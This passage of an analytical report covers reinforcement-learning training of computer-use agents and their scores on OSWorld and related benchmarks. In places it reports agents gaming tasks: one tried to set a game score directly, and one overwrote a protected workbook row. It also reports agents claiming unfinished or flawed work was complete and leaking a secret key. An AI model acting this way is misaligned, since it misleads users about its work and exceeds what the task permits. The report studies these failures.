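The other remedy is to choose tasks of medium difficulty. On the 300-step task, each group of 16 attempts uses 5.3 million tokens and nearly 7 hours of virtual-machine time. At a success rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups contain both successes and failures, so the agent would need about 35 million tokens and 45 machine-hours for each group it can learn from. Amazon AGI Lab tracks recent success rates and suggests concentrating on tasks that the agent completes about 30–70% of the time. This works only if somebody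 keeps supplying harder tasks as the agent improves. AlphaZero didn't need this because it played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did.

### What RL added to imitation

Agents that get both kinds of training improve for two reasons, and a final score doesn't show how much each contributed. Three public projects report enough information to attempt an estimate.

| Project | Before | After imitation | After RL |
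|---|---|---|---|
| ComputerRL, 14 billion parameters | 15.2% | 31.9% | 45.8% |
| UI-TARS-2, 230 billion parameters | – | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| CUA-Gym, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | about 53% | 62.1% |

The first two rows give scores on OSWorld and the third on its corrected version, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The change within each row matters more than the differences between rows.

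In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with a text model that was poor at computer use. They collected attempts by several commercial models at tasks with automatic checkers, and trained their own model to imitate the successful ones. For tasks that every model failed, they picked a model at random at each step. This sometimes worked, which gave their own model successful examples of those tasks too.

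Imitation added 16.7 points overall, and the later stages added 13.9. But the later stages added more than imitation in the hardest category, work across several applications. Imitation raised the score there from 3.3% to 10.8%, and the later training raised it to 27.2%, so RL did more than refine what the agent had learned by imitation.

The agent could use ready-made commands as well as clicks, though. Even without further training, GPT-4o scored 26.2% with both and 11.2% with clicks alone. So *ComputerRL* shows that RL works when an agent combines commands with clicks, but it is weaker evidence about screen control alone. The version Lai and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 used partly different starting models and reached 48.9%.

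RL seems to have added much less to UI-TARS-2, whose OSWorld score rose only from 43.0% to 47.5%. But some of the 43.0% already came from RL, because ByteDance trained the model in repeated cycles, and each cycle's imitation data included the best attempts by the previous cycle's RL-trained model. The RL tasks were also mostly in web browsers, whereas OSWorld tests desktop work. On Online-Mind2Web, which is closer to the training tasks, the score rose from 83.7% to 88.2%.

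In *CUA-Gym*, almost all of the gain came from RL. Training the smaller model to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed its score, presumably because Alibaba had already trained it to use computers. RL then added about nine points. The two stages together raised the larger model's score from 62.2% to 72.6%. Each result comes from a single run, so part of the difference may be luck.

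Amazon AGI Lab doesn't give comparable scores, but it reports that extra training on mathematics and coding problems, without any web tasks, made a model better at web tasks in the company's internal tests. In one example, the original model kept scrolling and gave up, while the model with the extra training worked out that customer reviews might be under Marketing, then User Content. The lab therefore starts with a strong reasoning model and keeps mixing reasoning problems into both imitation and RL, because too much practice on narrow tasks can weaken the model's reasoning.

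### Where training stalled

Lai and colleagues' agent stopped improving after a couple of hundred steps of RL. Its *entropy*, a measure of how varied its actions are, had fallen steadily. As training makes successful actions more likely, a model tries fewer alternatives, until its attempts at a task all look alike and there are no differences to learn from.

To restart training, Lai and colleagues collected the agent's successful attempts from RL. These attempts came from different stages of training, so they often solved the same task in different ways. The researchers randomly picked some for each task and trained the agent to imitate them. Its score fell slightly, from 42.0% to 41.5%, but its choices became more varied again. A second period of RL then raised the score to 45.8%. An agent that continued RL without the imitation step earned less reward.

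ByteDance ran into a different problem with UI-TARS-2, which learned through PPO, the older algorithm that uses a second network to predict reward. In early trials, those predictions were often higher when the actual reward was lower. Training the second network by itself first, until its predictions settled, led to consistently higher rewards. Variety, measured as entropy, often rose during training on both screen tasks and games rather than collapsing, so the stall in *ComputerRL* was not inevitable.

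ByteDance's agent also practised simple browser games, and its scores on some of them stopped improving. RL raised the average from 44% to 60% of human performance, but the score on one puzzle fell from 84.9 to 63.9. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that the starting model's reasoning set a ceiling on its scores in several games that more training steps would not have raised. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Results on other games are evidence against a strict ceiling. On Free-the-key, for example, the agent began with a score of zero and learned to make some progress.

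In *CUA-Gym*, the number of training tasks limited improvement. With 1,400 or 3,000 tasks, the smaller model levelled off not far above its starting score, but with 12,000 it was still improving when the run ended.

Ordinary engineering or more practice material fixed most of these stalls, which favours the view that the method works but takes effort. But all of this training used fairly short tasks. Wang et al. class a task of three to ten steps as medium, and their larger model took about 20 steps per attempt on OSWorld. He et al. stopped practice attempts at 20 steps. None of these projects trained an agent on tasks that need 300 steps, so there is little public evidence on how serious the problems of cost and credit assignment are at that length.

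### Work that no program can check

A program can check the total on an expense claim, but it can't easily check whether a summary is fair or a reply to an angry customer is tactful. In an essay on Moravec's paradox, Narayanan gave this kind of difficulty as a reason to expect slow progress in law. If the same holds for office work, RL could make agents excellent at the checkable parts and leave people to do the rest.

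Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues instead that verifiability is a matter of degree. On this view, the usual methods still work when answers are hard to check, though they take longer, and some skill carries over from tasks that are easy to check. Todd thinks people mistake AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks for AI not improving at them, and estimates that it is only a couple of years behind on them.

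Slow adoption of agents wouldn't settle whether computer work can be turned into a training signal, since the obstacle may lie outside the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the transformation of society to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. Training depends on whether a model can supply a good enough reward where a program can't.

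Developers already use models this way. Mishra describes agents that grade work against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. ByteDance had no checkers or reference answers for general tasks on 690 websites, so it trained UI-TARS-2 itself to judge attempts from the text record and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, this judge scored 83.8 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of real successes it passed. It passed a fairly high number of failed attempts, but training still worked, and researchers who inspected the rewards found no substantial cheating.

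*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* explains this by noting that a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake still reinforces mostly good behaviour. That is plausible for a short web task. It is less reassuring for an expense claim that is 90% correct, because passing it would reward the carelessness that the developer wants to remove. Wrongly awarded passes can also make training unstable, as they did in ZeroGUI, an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite.

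Developers could make judging several times more thorough without slowing training much. In *OS-Themis* (2026), collecting a batch of attempts took 3,420 seconds and judging them took 118, about 3% as long. In a separate test, the judge processed about 165,000 tokens per attempt, so it was already using more than the final screen.

The evidence for judges so far comes mainly from tasks whose completion shows on the screen, such as finding a product or changing a setting. Judging tact or fairness is very different. He and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5, to mark their final tests, so a weakness shared by the training judge and the test judge could have gone unnoticed. Programs mark most OSWorld tasks, so the gains there don't have this problem, but they also don't show whether an agent has learned to do work that a program can't mark.

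## How well do agents now do short computer tasks?

Most of the scores so far come from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks for a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Developers often leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive. One script sets up the machine for each task, and another checks the files and settings at the end, not the steps the agent took. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the tasks involve more than one program. About 8% are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes those only by saying they can't be done.

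A perfect user could finish most tasks in fewer than ten actions. Agents explore and make mistakes, so they typically take about 30. A few tasks are much longer, such as marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, which takes at least 104 actions.

In 2024 the best model completed 12.2% of the tasks, while college students completed 72.4%. The models failed mostly because they could not find things on the screen or did not know how the programs worked.

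### From 12% to 86%

| Date | Model | Score | Disclosed training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the first study | 12.2% | An existing general model |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | None |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Imitation, then RL, in outline |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | None |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | None |
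| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | None |

The developers themselves measured the scores from October 2024 to September 2025. The last two scores come from the OSWorld team's runs, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces.

The test also changed. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported faults. Websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors, and some checkers rejected correct work. For example, one task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The checker should have accepted the work whether or not the agent also changed the empty line between them. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined", which also applies to anyone building checkers for RL.

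The repair makes some comparisons look doubtful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* compared the new model's 61.4% with the 42.2% that Sonnet 4 had scored four months earlier on the unrepaired test. The OSWorld team found a similar improvement when it ran both models on the repaired version with a limit of 100 steps. Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%.

Longer attempts explain part of the rise. In 2024 the standard limit was 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% under that limit, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, before the company raised it to 50 steps. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, so about 20 points of its 48-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from letting it work longer. But a model also has to use the extra steps well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 36% with either 50 or 100 steps.

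Better scaffolds can raise the score without any training. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 79.6% with Anthropic's earlier scaffold and 85.4% with a revised one. gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% after Anthropic fixed the tool for zooming in on the screen and let the model write eight times as much per turn. By mid-2026 the leading models were only a few points apart, so changes like these could decide which ranked first.

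Models passed the students' score of 72.4% in early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost exactly matched it, and Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.4 at 75%. But the students took the original test, which had faults, and some had to learn unfamiliar programs as they went. They would probably do better on the repaired version, so their score is a low estimate of human performance. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 still lagged behind the most skilled human users.

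### How much of the rise can be credited to RL?

The clearest case from a leading laboratory is OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which learned partly through RL. OpenAI reported a score of 38.1%, compared with a previous best of 22.0%. The OSWorld team later measured 31.3% on the repaired test, so part of that lead may have come from OpenAI's own test conditions. Developers' scores aren't always higher than the OSWorld team's. R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's own result for Fable 5 as 85.0%, one percentage point below the OSWorld team's.

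The leading laboratories have said much less about later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities, including the best computer use at the time, to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". RL therefore probably played a part, but this statement doesn't show how large a part.

The open projects are more informative. OpenCUA reached 45.0% through imitation. *CUA-Gym* used RL to raise the score of a model that could already use a computer from 62.2% to 72.6%, so a published RL method has matched the students' score. Outsiders can't tell what produced Fable 5's 13-point lead over *CUA-Gym*.

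Reasoning also seems to help. XLANG Lab reports scores of about 5% for GPT-4o and up to 23.0% for o3, which it says had no specific training for computer use. Pairing o3 with Jedi, a small model that locates things on the screen, raised the score to 51.0%. So o3 often chose the right action but could not locate where to click. This is some of the best evidence for Patel's suggestion that models already have much of the ability and need only a few restrictions removed.

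But XLANG Lab attributed the performance of the leading models of 2025 mainly to large amounts of recorded human work, which reasoning had not required. Computer use also improved more gradually than reasoning. OpenAI made its large gain on the AIME in one step, from GPT-4o to o1, while Anthropic took sixteen months and several models to make a similar gain on OSWorld.

### What passing and failing mean

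Fable 5 scored 86.0%, so it failed about 50 of 361 tasks. Some of those failures were probably caused by flaws in the test, since Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks, or 36, have serious errors. In one, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires the pickup and return times to be noon, which the instruction doesn't mention.

Other instructions are ambiguous. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this meant moving the box or the text inside it. Even a model that uses the software well can guess the wrong meaning.

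Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often benchmarks wrongly record failures. They took 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, 57 of them from OSWorld. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, including its screenshots, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including every one on which the models disagreed. The reviews showed that 15.3% of the 150 verdicts were wrong. For OSWorld the figure was 17.5%, which included eight correct solutions that the checker had rejected and two attempts at impossible tasks, one of which asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

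If the same share of Fable 5's failures were wrong, its corrected score would be

$$86.0\% + 0.175 \times 14.0\% \approx 88.5\%$$

The true correction could be larger, because every agent fails an impossible task, so such tasks make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. It could also be smaller, or even negative, because some checkers are too lenient and Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes. One task asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%, and its checker would accept 10%, which is far too small to read. OSWorld is therefore a poor way to rank the best models.

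The audit also suggests that agents now fail for different reasons than in 2024, when finding things on the screen was a main weakness. Of the 122 genuine failures across the five benchmarks, only 14% came from wrong clicks and similar execution errors. Poor planning caused 35%, and failure to check results or respond to them caused 39%. The most common single fault was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results". These proportions are rough, since the two AI reviewers often disagreed about causes.

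### Nine small goals in a row

*OSWorld-Pro*, the NVIDIA researchers' test that scores individual subgoals, is harder to pass by doing just one thing well. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals, and the agent must finish each before it can do the next. A task uses 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judges the attempts. When judging whether a subgoal was complete, it agreed with human annotators 94.1% of the time, and a second human agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

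Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of these tasks. It scored 83.4% on OSWorld, but the tasks there are different, so the lower score does not mean the OSWorld score was too high. The gap was much larger for MiniMax M3, an open model from China, which scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on these tasks.

A rough calculation shows how two models can look similar on one test and so different on the other. If every subgoal is equally hard and each success is independent, a model's success rate per subgoal is

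$$0.757^{1/9.2} \approx 0.97 \quad\text{for Opus 5}, \qquad 0.289^{1/9.2} \approx 0.87 \quad\text{for MiniMax M3}$$

A ten-point difference per subgoal thus becomes a 47-point difference over a whole task. On OSWorld, where most tasks have a single goal, the two models are only eight points apart.

Task length is probably only part of the explanation. MiniMax M3 did worst on tasks set in less common versions of Linux, scoring 10.1%, so it may have trained in environments much like OSWorld's. It also had trouble with basic actions. Only 39% of its clicks brought it closer to a subgoal, compared with 89% for Opus 5. For drags, the figures were lower, at 24% for MiniMax M3 and 74% for Opus 5.

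Even Opus 5 could waste a lot of effort. In one attempt, it completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. OSWorld's checker would have recorded only that it passed.

### Office work at 98%

By December 2026 the best models could do nearly all the short office tasks they were tested on. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most tasks allowed up to 120 turns, so many were probably longer than a typical OSWorld task.

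The 98% includes partial credit, because the grader gives credit for each correct item in the saved files. That hardly matters here, since Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks and lost points only on the two that require following a drawn line. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, but found no fair way to separate the top models by how well they use the browser.

Five of the seven models whose errors it examined lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. A misread figure is hard for the model to catch because nothing signals the error. The instructions told models to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Most of these attempts presumably came from weaker models,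 since the best ones lose so few points, but whichever model it was, a user would have had to check the file to find the mistake.

Running the task again often doesn't help. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. RL would also have no successful attempts to reinforce on those items.

### Clicking or writing code?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents do well largely by avoiding the interface. Its examples come from the long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*. The best strict score it cites for these tasks is 20.6%, which has since risen to 32.0% on Steel.dev's list. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address the booking form sends its data to, and submitted the reservation there directly. When asked to combine two pictures in an image editor, it wrote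 a Python script instead. Steelman Labs says that models do this because they can't use interfaces as well as people can. The company is developing a rival design, in which one model plans while another, faster model controls the mouse and keyboard.

OSWorld scores don't show whether an agent did a task through the graphical interface or by writing code. Yutori lists Fable 5's score of 86.0% among results obtained without a separate coding tool, but an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages this way to put contact details into a spreadsheet.

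The office study is a better test because the models could use only the screen in its browser runs. The top models scored almost as well that way as they did when they could write code, so in ordinary office software they use code by choice rather than because they can't click.

They also have a good reason to choose code. The office study found that, for today's models, it was cheaper and slightly more accurate than using the interface directly. The difference in cost was larger on 25 longer banking tasks, where code cost about 80% less for GPT-6.1 Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. Steelman Labs, which says that using the interface directly would be cheaper, faster and more reliable, could fairly reply that clicking is expensive only because a very large model has to process a new screenshot each time. Its design might fix that, but the essay provides a demonstration video of it and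 no test scores.

The criticism is stronger for tasks where the screen changes on its own. An agent that sees a series of still pictures misses whatever happens between them. Spreadsheet tasks don't test for this, because the screen stays the same until the next click. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges that require ordinary reaction times and mouse control. People complete more than 95% of them, and models do far worse. The low success rate for dragging in *OSWorld-Pro* also suggests that continuous movements remain harder than clicks.

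An agent can also defeat the purpose of a task by bypassing the interface. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 by sending the number directly to the program.

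## Why are long tasks harder, and is the gap closing?

Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but only 20.6% of the long ones in *OSWorld 2.0*. Some drop was bound to happen, because small chances of failure multiply over a long task, as they did over the subgoals in OSWorld-Pro. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

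$$P = p^n$$

Tasks on the older test take about 30 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on the newer one. At those lengths the formula gives:

| Reliability per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% |
| 99.8% | 94% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

The second row is close to Opus 4.8's two scores. To have an even chance of completing a 318-step task, an agent needs to be about 99.8% reliable at each step.

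Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.8% adds 20 percentage points to the success rate on the short tasks and 49 on the long ones. Even if single steps improve steadily, success on long tasks could therefore stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly.

### Mistakes an agent can undo

The formula is too harsh, since many mistakes do no lasting damage. An agent that types 20 instead of 200 can retype it. Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step and $r$ the share of mistakes that the agent notices and fixes. Ignoring the extra steps that the fixes take, the chance of success becomes

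$$P = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 318 steps, it succeeds 4% of the time when it fixes none of its mistakes, 20% when it fixes half, and 53% when it fixes four in five. It makes about three mistakes per task on average, so most of the improvement from 4% to 53% comes from fixing two or three errors. A developer can therefore make an agent much better at long tasks by improving how well it fixes mistakes, without making any single click more reliable.

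Some mistakes can't be undone, though. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a code project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, without noticing that one of the files contained a secret key. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't make the key secret again. Other mistakes, such as misreading a figure, give the agent no sign that anything went wrong.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, timed skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the results to define a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long skilled people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

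The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) reanalysed METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Ord found that the results roughly fitted a simple rule, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length $t$ is

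$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Ord's rule implies that tasks must be much shorter for a model to complete them with high reliability. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By Ord's rule, that model would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 93 minutes, and 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 4 minutes.

METR's own estimate of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was lower still, at 27 minutes. So the model failed more often on short tasks than the rule predicts, given how well it did on long ones. We should expect this if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, because an agent may lack something it needs for certain tasks, even short ones, and still complete other, longer tasks reliably. Ord also noticed that people's success rate in the data fell more slowly with length than the rule predicts, and suggested that people may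 be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested long execution more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any decline must come from repeating the same easy operation. Even models that made no mistakes on the first turn got worse on later turns.

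To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into a chosen share of the totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. Larger models were also affected, but models trained to reason before answering were not. Those models could also carry out many more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than a thousand.

The error rate can therefore rise during a task as mistakes pile up. The RL that taught models to reason seems to have removed one cause of this rise without any practice on long computer tasks. This is some evidence that the same methods can work for computer use, although the task tested was adding up numbers, which doesn't require an agent to notice which of forty emails matters.

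Opus 4.8's scores allow a rough check on computer use. If we scale up its 83.5% on the short test by the ratio of the step counts, the prediction for long tasks is

$$0.835^{318/30} \approx 0.15$$

This prediction is close to the 18.5% that Opus 4.8 scored when it took one action at a time, but it uses Opus 4.7's average of 318 steps. Opus 4.8 needed only about 190, which gives a prediction of 32%. If length means human time, the long tasks are about 48 times as long as the short ones, and the prediction falls to 0.02%. The constant-error model explains why we should expect a large drop, but we can't use it to predict the size of the drop until we decide what counts as a step.

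### What the long test contains

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026. About 70% of its 108 tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. To keep the tasks repeatable, the researchers built their own versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a visa application portal. In some tasks, the agent receives a new message while it works. Others include a simulated user, played by a language model, who reveals certain facts only if the agent asks.

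Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible and that the scoring was fair. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Programs do most of the scoring, and AI judges supply 11.5% of the total score. However, the tasks may be less like real professional work than the researchers intended. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and practice with the software. Interviews with working professionals produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

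Each agent could take up to 500 steps. "Batched" in the table means that the model could request several actions at once.

| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

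A user who pays for every attempt but can use only complete results would spend about $350 per completed task with Opus 4.8 and about $200 with GPT-5.5. These figures exclude the cost of checking which results are complete.

Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% averages over tasks with very different results. If it passed each of 27 checkpoints independently at that rate, it would pass all 27 about once in ten million attempts, yet it completed one task in five. Its successes must cluster, with some tasks going well throughout and others going wrong early or in several places at once. A single misunderstanding near the start could make it fail many checkpoints, which is a different problem from making many unrelated mistakes.

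Models had lower strict scores on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of those that take 137–163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. Each group contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks, so a model that scored zero could still have a true success rate of several per cent.

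But length can't be the whole explanation, since short tasks were hard too. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 0.7), and 44% had an average below 0.3. These percentages imply that there were only nine such tasks, so they are weak evidence about short tasks in general. XLANG Lab mentions closing a pop-up that moves around the screen and checking by eye whether an edited picture looks right. A person can do both easily, but an agent that sees only one screenshot every few seconds may not be able to do either.

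### What goes wrong over 300 steps

*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents mostly knew how to click and write code, but failed because they lost track of what the task required. Some forgot explicit instructions, such as a file's name or format, by the time they produced the file.

In one task, an agent processes purchase orders while colleagues send chat messages. A new message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading about something else, and a later correction changes the budget and permitted suppliers. Agents often kept to their earlier plan. In a visa task, some agents submitted an incomplete form when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

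These failures can't explain most of the results, because only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent works and only 6 require it to ask the user something. Far more tasks require the agent to combine information from several places (46), infer unstated facts (43), keep track of many items (43) or choose between conflicting records (39). The expense claim described at the beginning involves several of these. Agents scored lowest on tasks where they had to find facts missing from the instruction and keep them up to date.

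The two leading families of models failed in different ways. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the program itself and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's approval. On the expense claim, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence correctly over a long series of screens, then submitted the form with errors in the daily allowance and the attachments.

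XLANG Lab emphasizes the finding that every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. But a share that small could come from an agent that repairs its mistakes very well or from one that doesn't repair them at all. An agent that makes three mistakes in 318 steps and needs five steps to fix each one would spend 15 steps, or about 5%, on repair.

The individual attempts are better evidence. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway, and they often didn't revise an earlier decision when they saw new evidence. By the arithmetic above, these failures could account for much of the gap between short and long tasks.

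R1-Zero learned a similar habit through RL when it began rechecking its reasoning because doing so earned more reward. A verifier that checks every detail of a long computer task would reward the same behaviour, if developers can run enough attempts and some of them succeed.

### What scaffolds add

Some of the difficulty of long tasks comes from the software around the model, which developers can change without further training. The simplest change is to let the model request several actions per turn. When Opus 4.7 could do this, its average number of turns fell from 318 to 161, and its strict score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. Opus 4.8's strict score rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. On a test this size, those gains are roughly five more tasks for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.8, so chance could explain much of them. The drop in turns is more certain, and it matters because every turn takes time and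 the screen may change before the next one.

The step limit can also hide what an agent is able to do. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores under three limits:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2 (Yutori's own model), batched | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

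Opus 4.7 ran out of steps, but GPT-5.5 did no better when allowed more than 300, because it stopped on its own after an average of 95 turns. It had presumably misclassified unfinished tasks as complete.

More reasoning has a similar limitation. According to Steel.dev, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% with medium reasoning to 41.5% with maximum reasoning, but its strict score fell slightly, from 9.3% to 8.3%. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that across models, extra computation mostly increased partial credit.

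Memory is a harder problem for a scaffold to solve. At the 1,100 tokens per step assumed earlier, a 318-step attempt produces about 350,000 tokens of screenshots and text. When the model's *context window*, the amount of text and images it can take in at once, fills up, developers often have the model summarise its earlier work, which is known as compaction. But a summary written at step 150 may leave out a receipt the model needs at step 290.

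OpenAI says that each round of compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, its programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes as it works and search its earlier context for anything the notes omit. OpenAI introduced this experimental feature for long programming sessions, so the feature's value for computer use is less clear.

Models have become better at finding things in a long record. On a test where models must find one of eight nearly identical passages in up to a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.3%. But searching helps only if the agent suspects there is something to look for. An agent that has forgotten that the company limits hotel costs, for example, has no reason to search for the limit.

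A more elaborate scaffold can save a lot of money. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports a 73.0% partial score for its agent Sai at $15.70 per task, about a fifth of what Opus 4.8 cost in June. Sai's strict score was 28.25%. In a run by Snorkel AI, which was also involved in the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had a lower partial score (68.3%) but a higher strict score (31.4%), so which agent ranks first depends on the score used. Steel.dev ranks by partial score because it separates the agents better, while Epoch AI charts the strict score.

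### The scores since June

Newer models score far higher than those from June 2026, but laboratories have tested them on different versions of the benchmark. The August release changed some tasks and some of the grading. OpenAI and Google used a subset of that release that works without internet access. Anthropic used the August release with later corrections, some of which it had suggested to the benchmark's creators.

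Results for Claude Opus 5 show how much these choices matter:

| Who ran Claude Opus 5, and on what | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| The benchmark's creators, August offline subset | – | 70.2% |
| Anthropic, at the model's launch | – | 70.6% |
| Anthropic, August release with further corrections | 39.6% | 75.4% |

The same model scored about five points higher in the second of Anthropic's two runs. The corrections to the test may well have made it fairer, since a broken checker rejects good work. But a company looking for faults in a test probably finds the ones that lower its own models' scores, so the corrections may also help Anthropic's models more than others.

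With that in mind, these are the later results, with Opus 4.8's from June for comparison:

| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, run by the benchmark's creators |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's own scaffold |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | 69.2% | August offline subset, best of three runs |
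| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 70.5% | August offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 72.6% | August offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with further corrections, average of five runs |

The Fable 5.1 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about as large as the change in Opus 5's score when conditions changed, so the table can't establish which model is better. Under identical conditions, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by only 2.5 points on the partial score and 2.1 on the strict one. Fable 5.1 scored zero whenever its safeguards interrupted a task, which probably lowered its result a little. Steel.dev omits Fable 5.1 and lists Muse Spark's 32.0% as the best strict score.

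Even the more cautious figure is a large improvement in a few months. By the first formula, a strict score of 20.6% over 318 steps corresponds to an uncorrected error in 0.50% of steps, a score of 32.0% to 0.36%, and a score of 41.7% to 0.27%. A 90% score would require an error rate of about 0.03%, so models are still far from reliable enough for a user to hand over an expense claim without checking it.

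Speed has improved as well. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are below the median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person, though the time saved may be smaller if someone has to check the agent's work.

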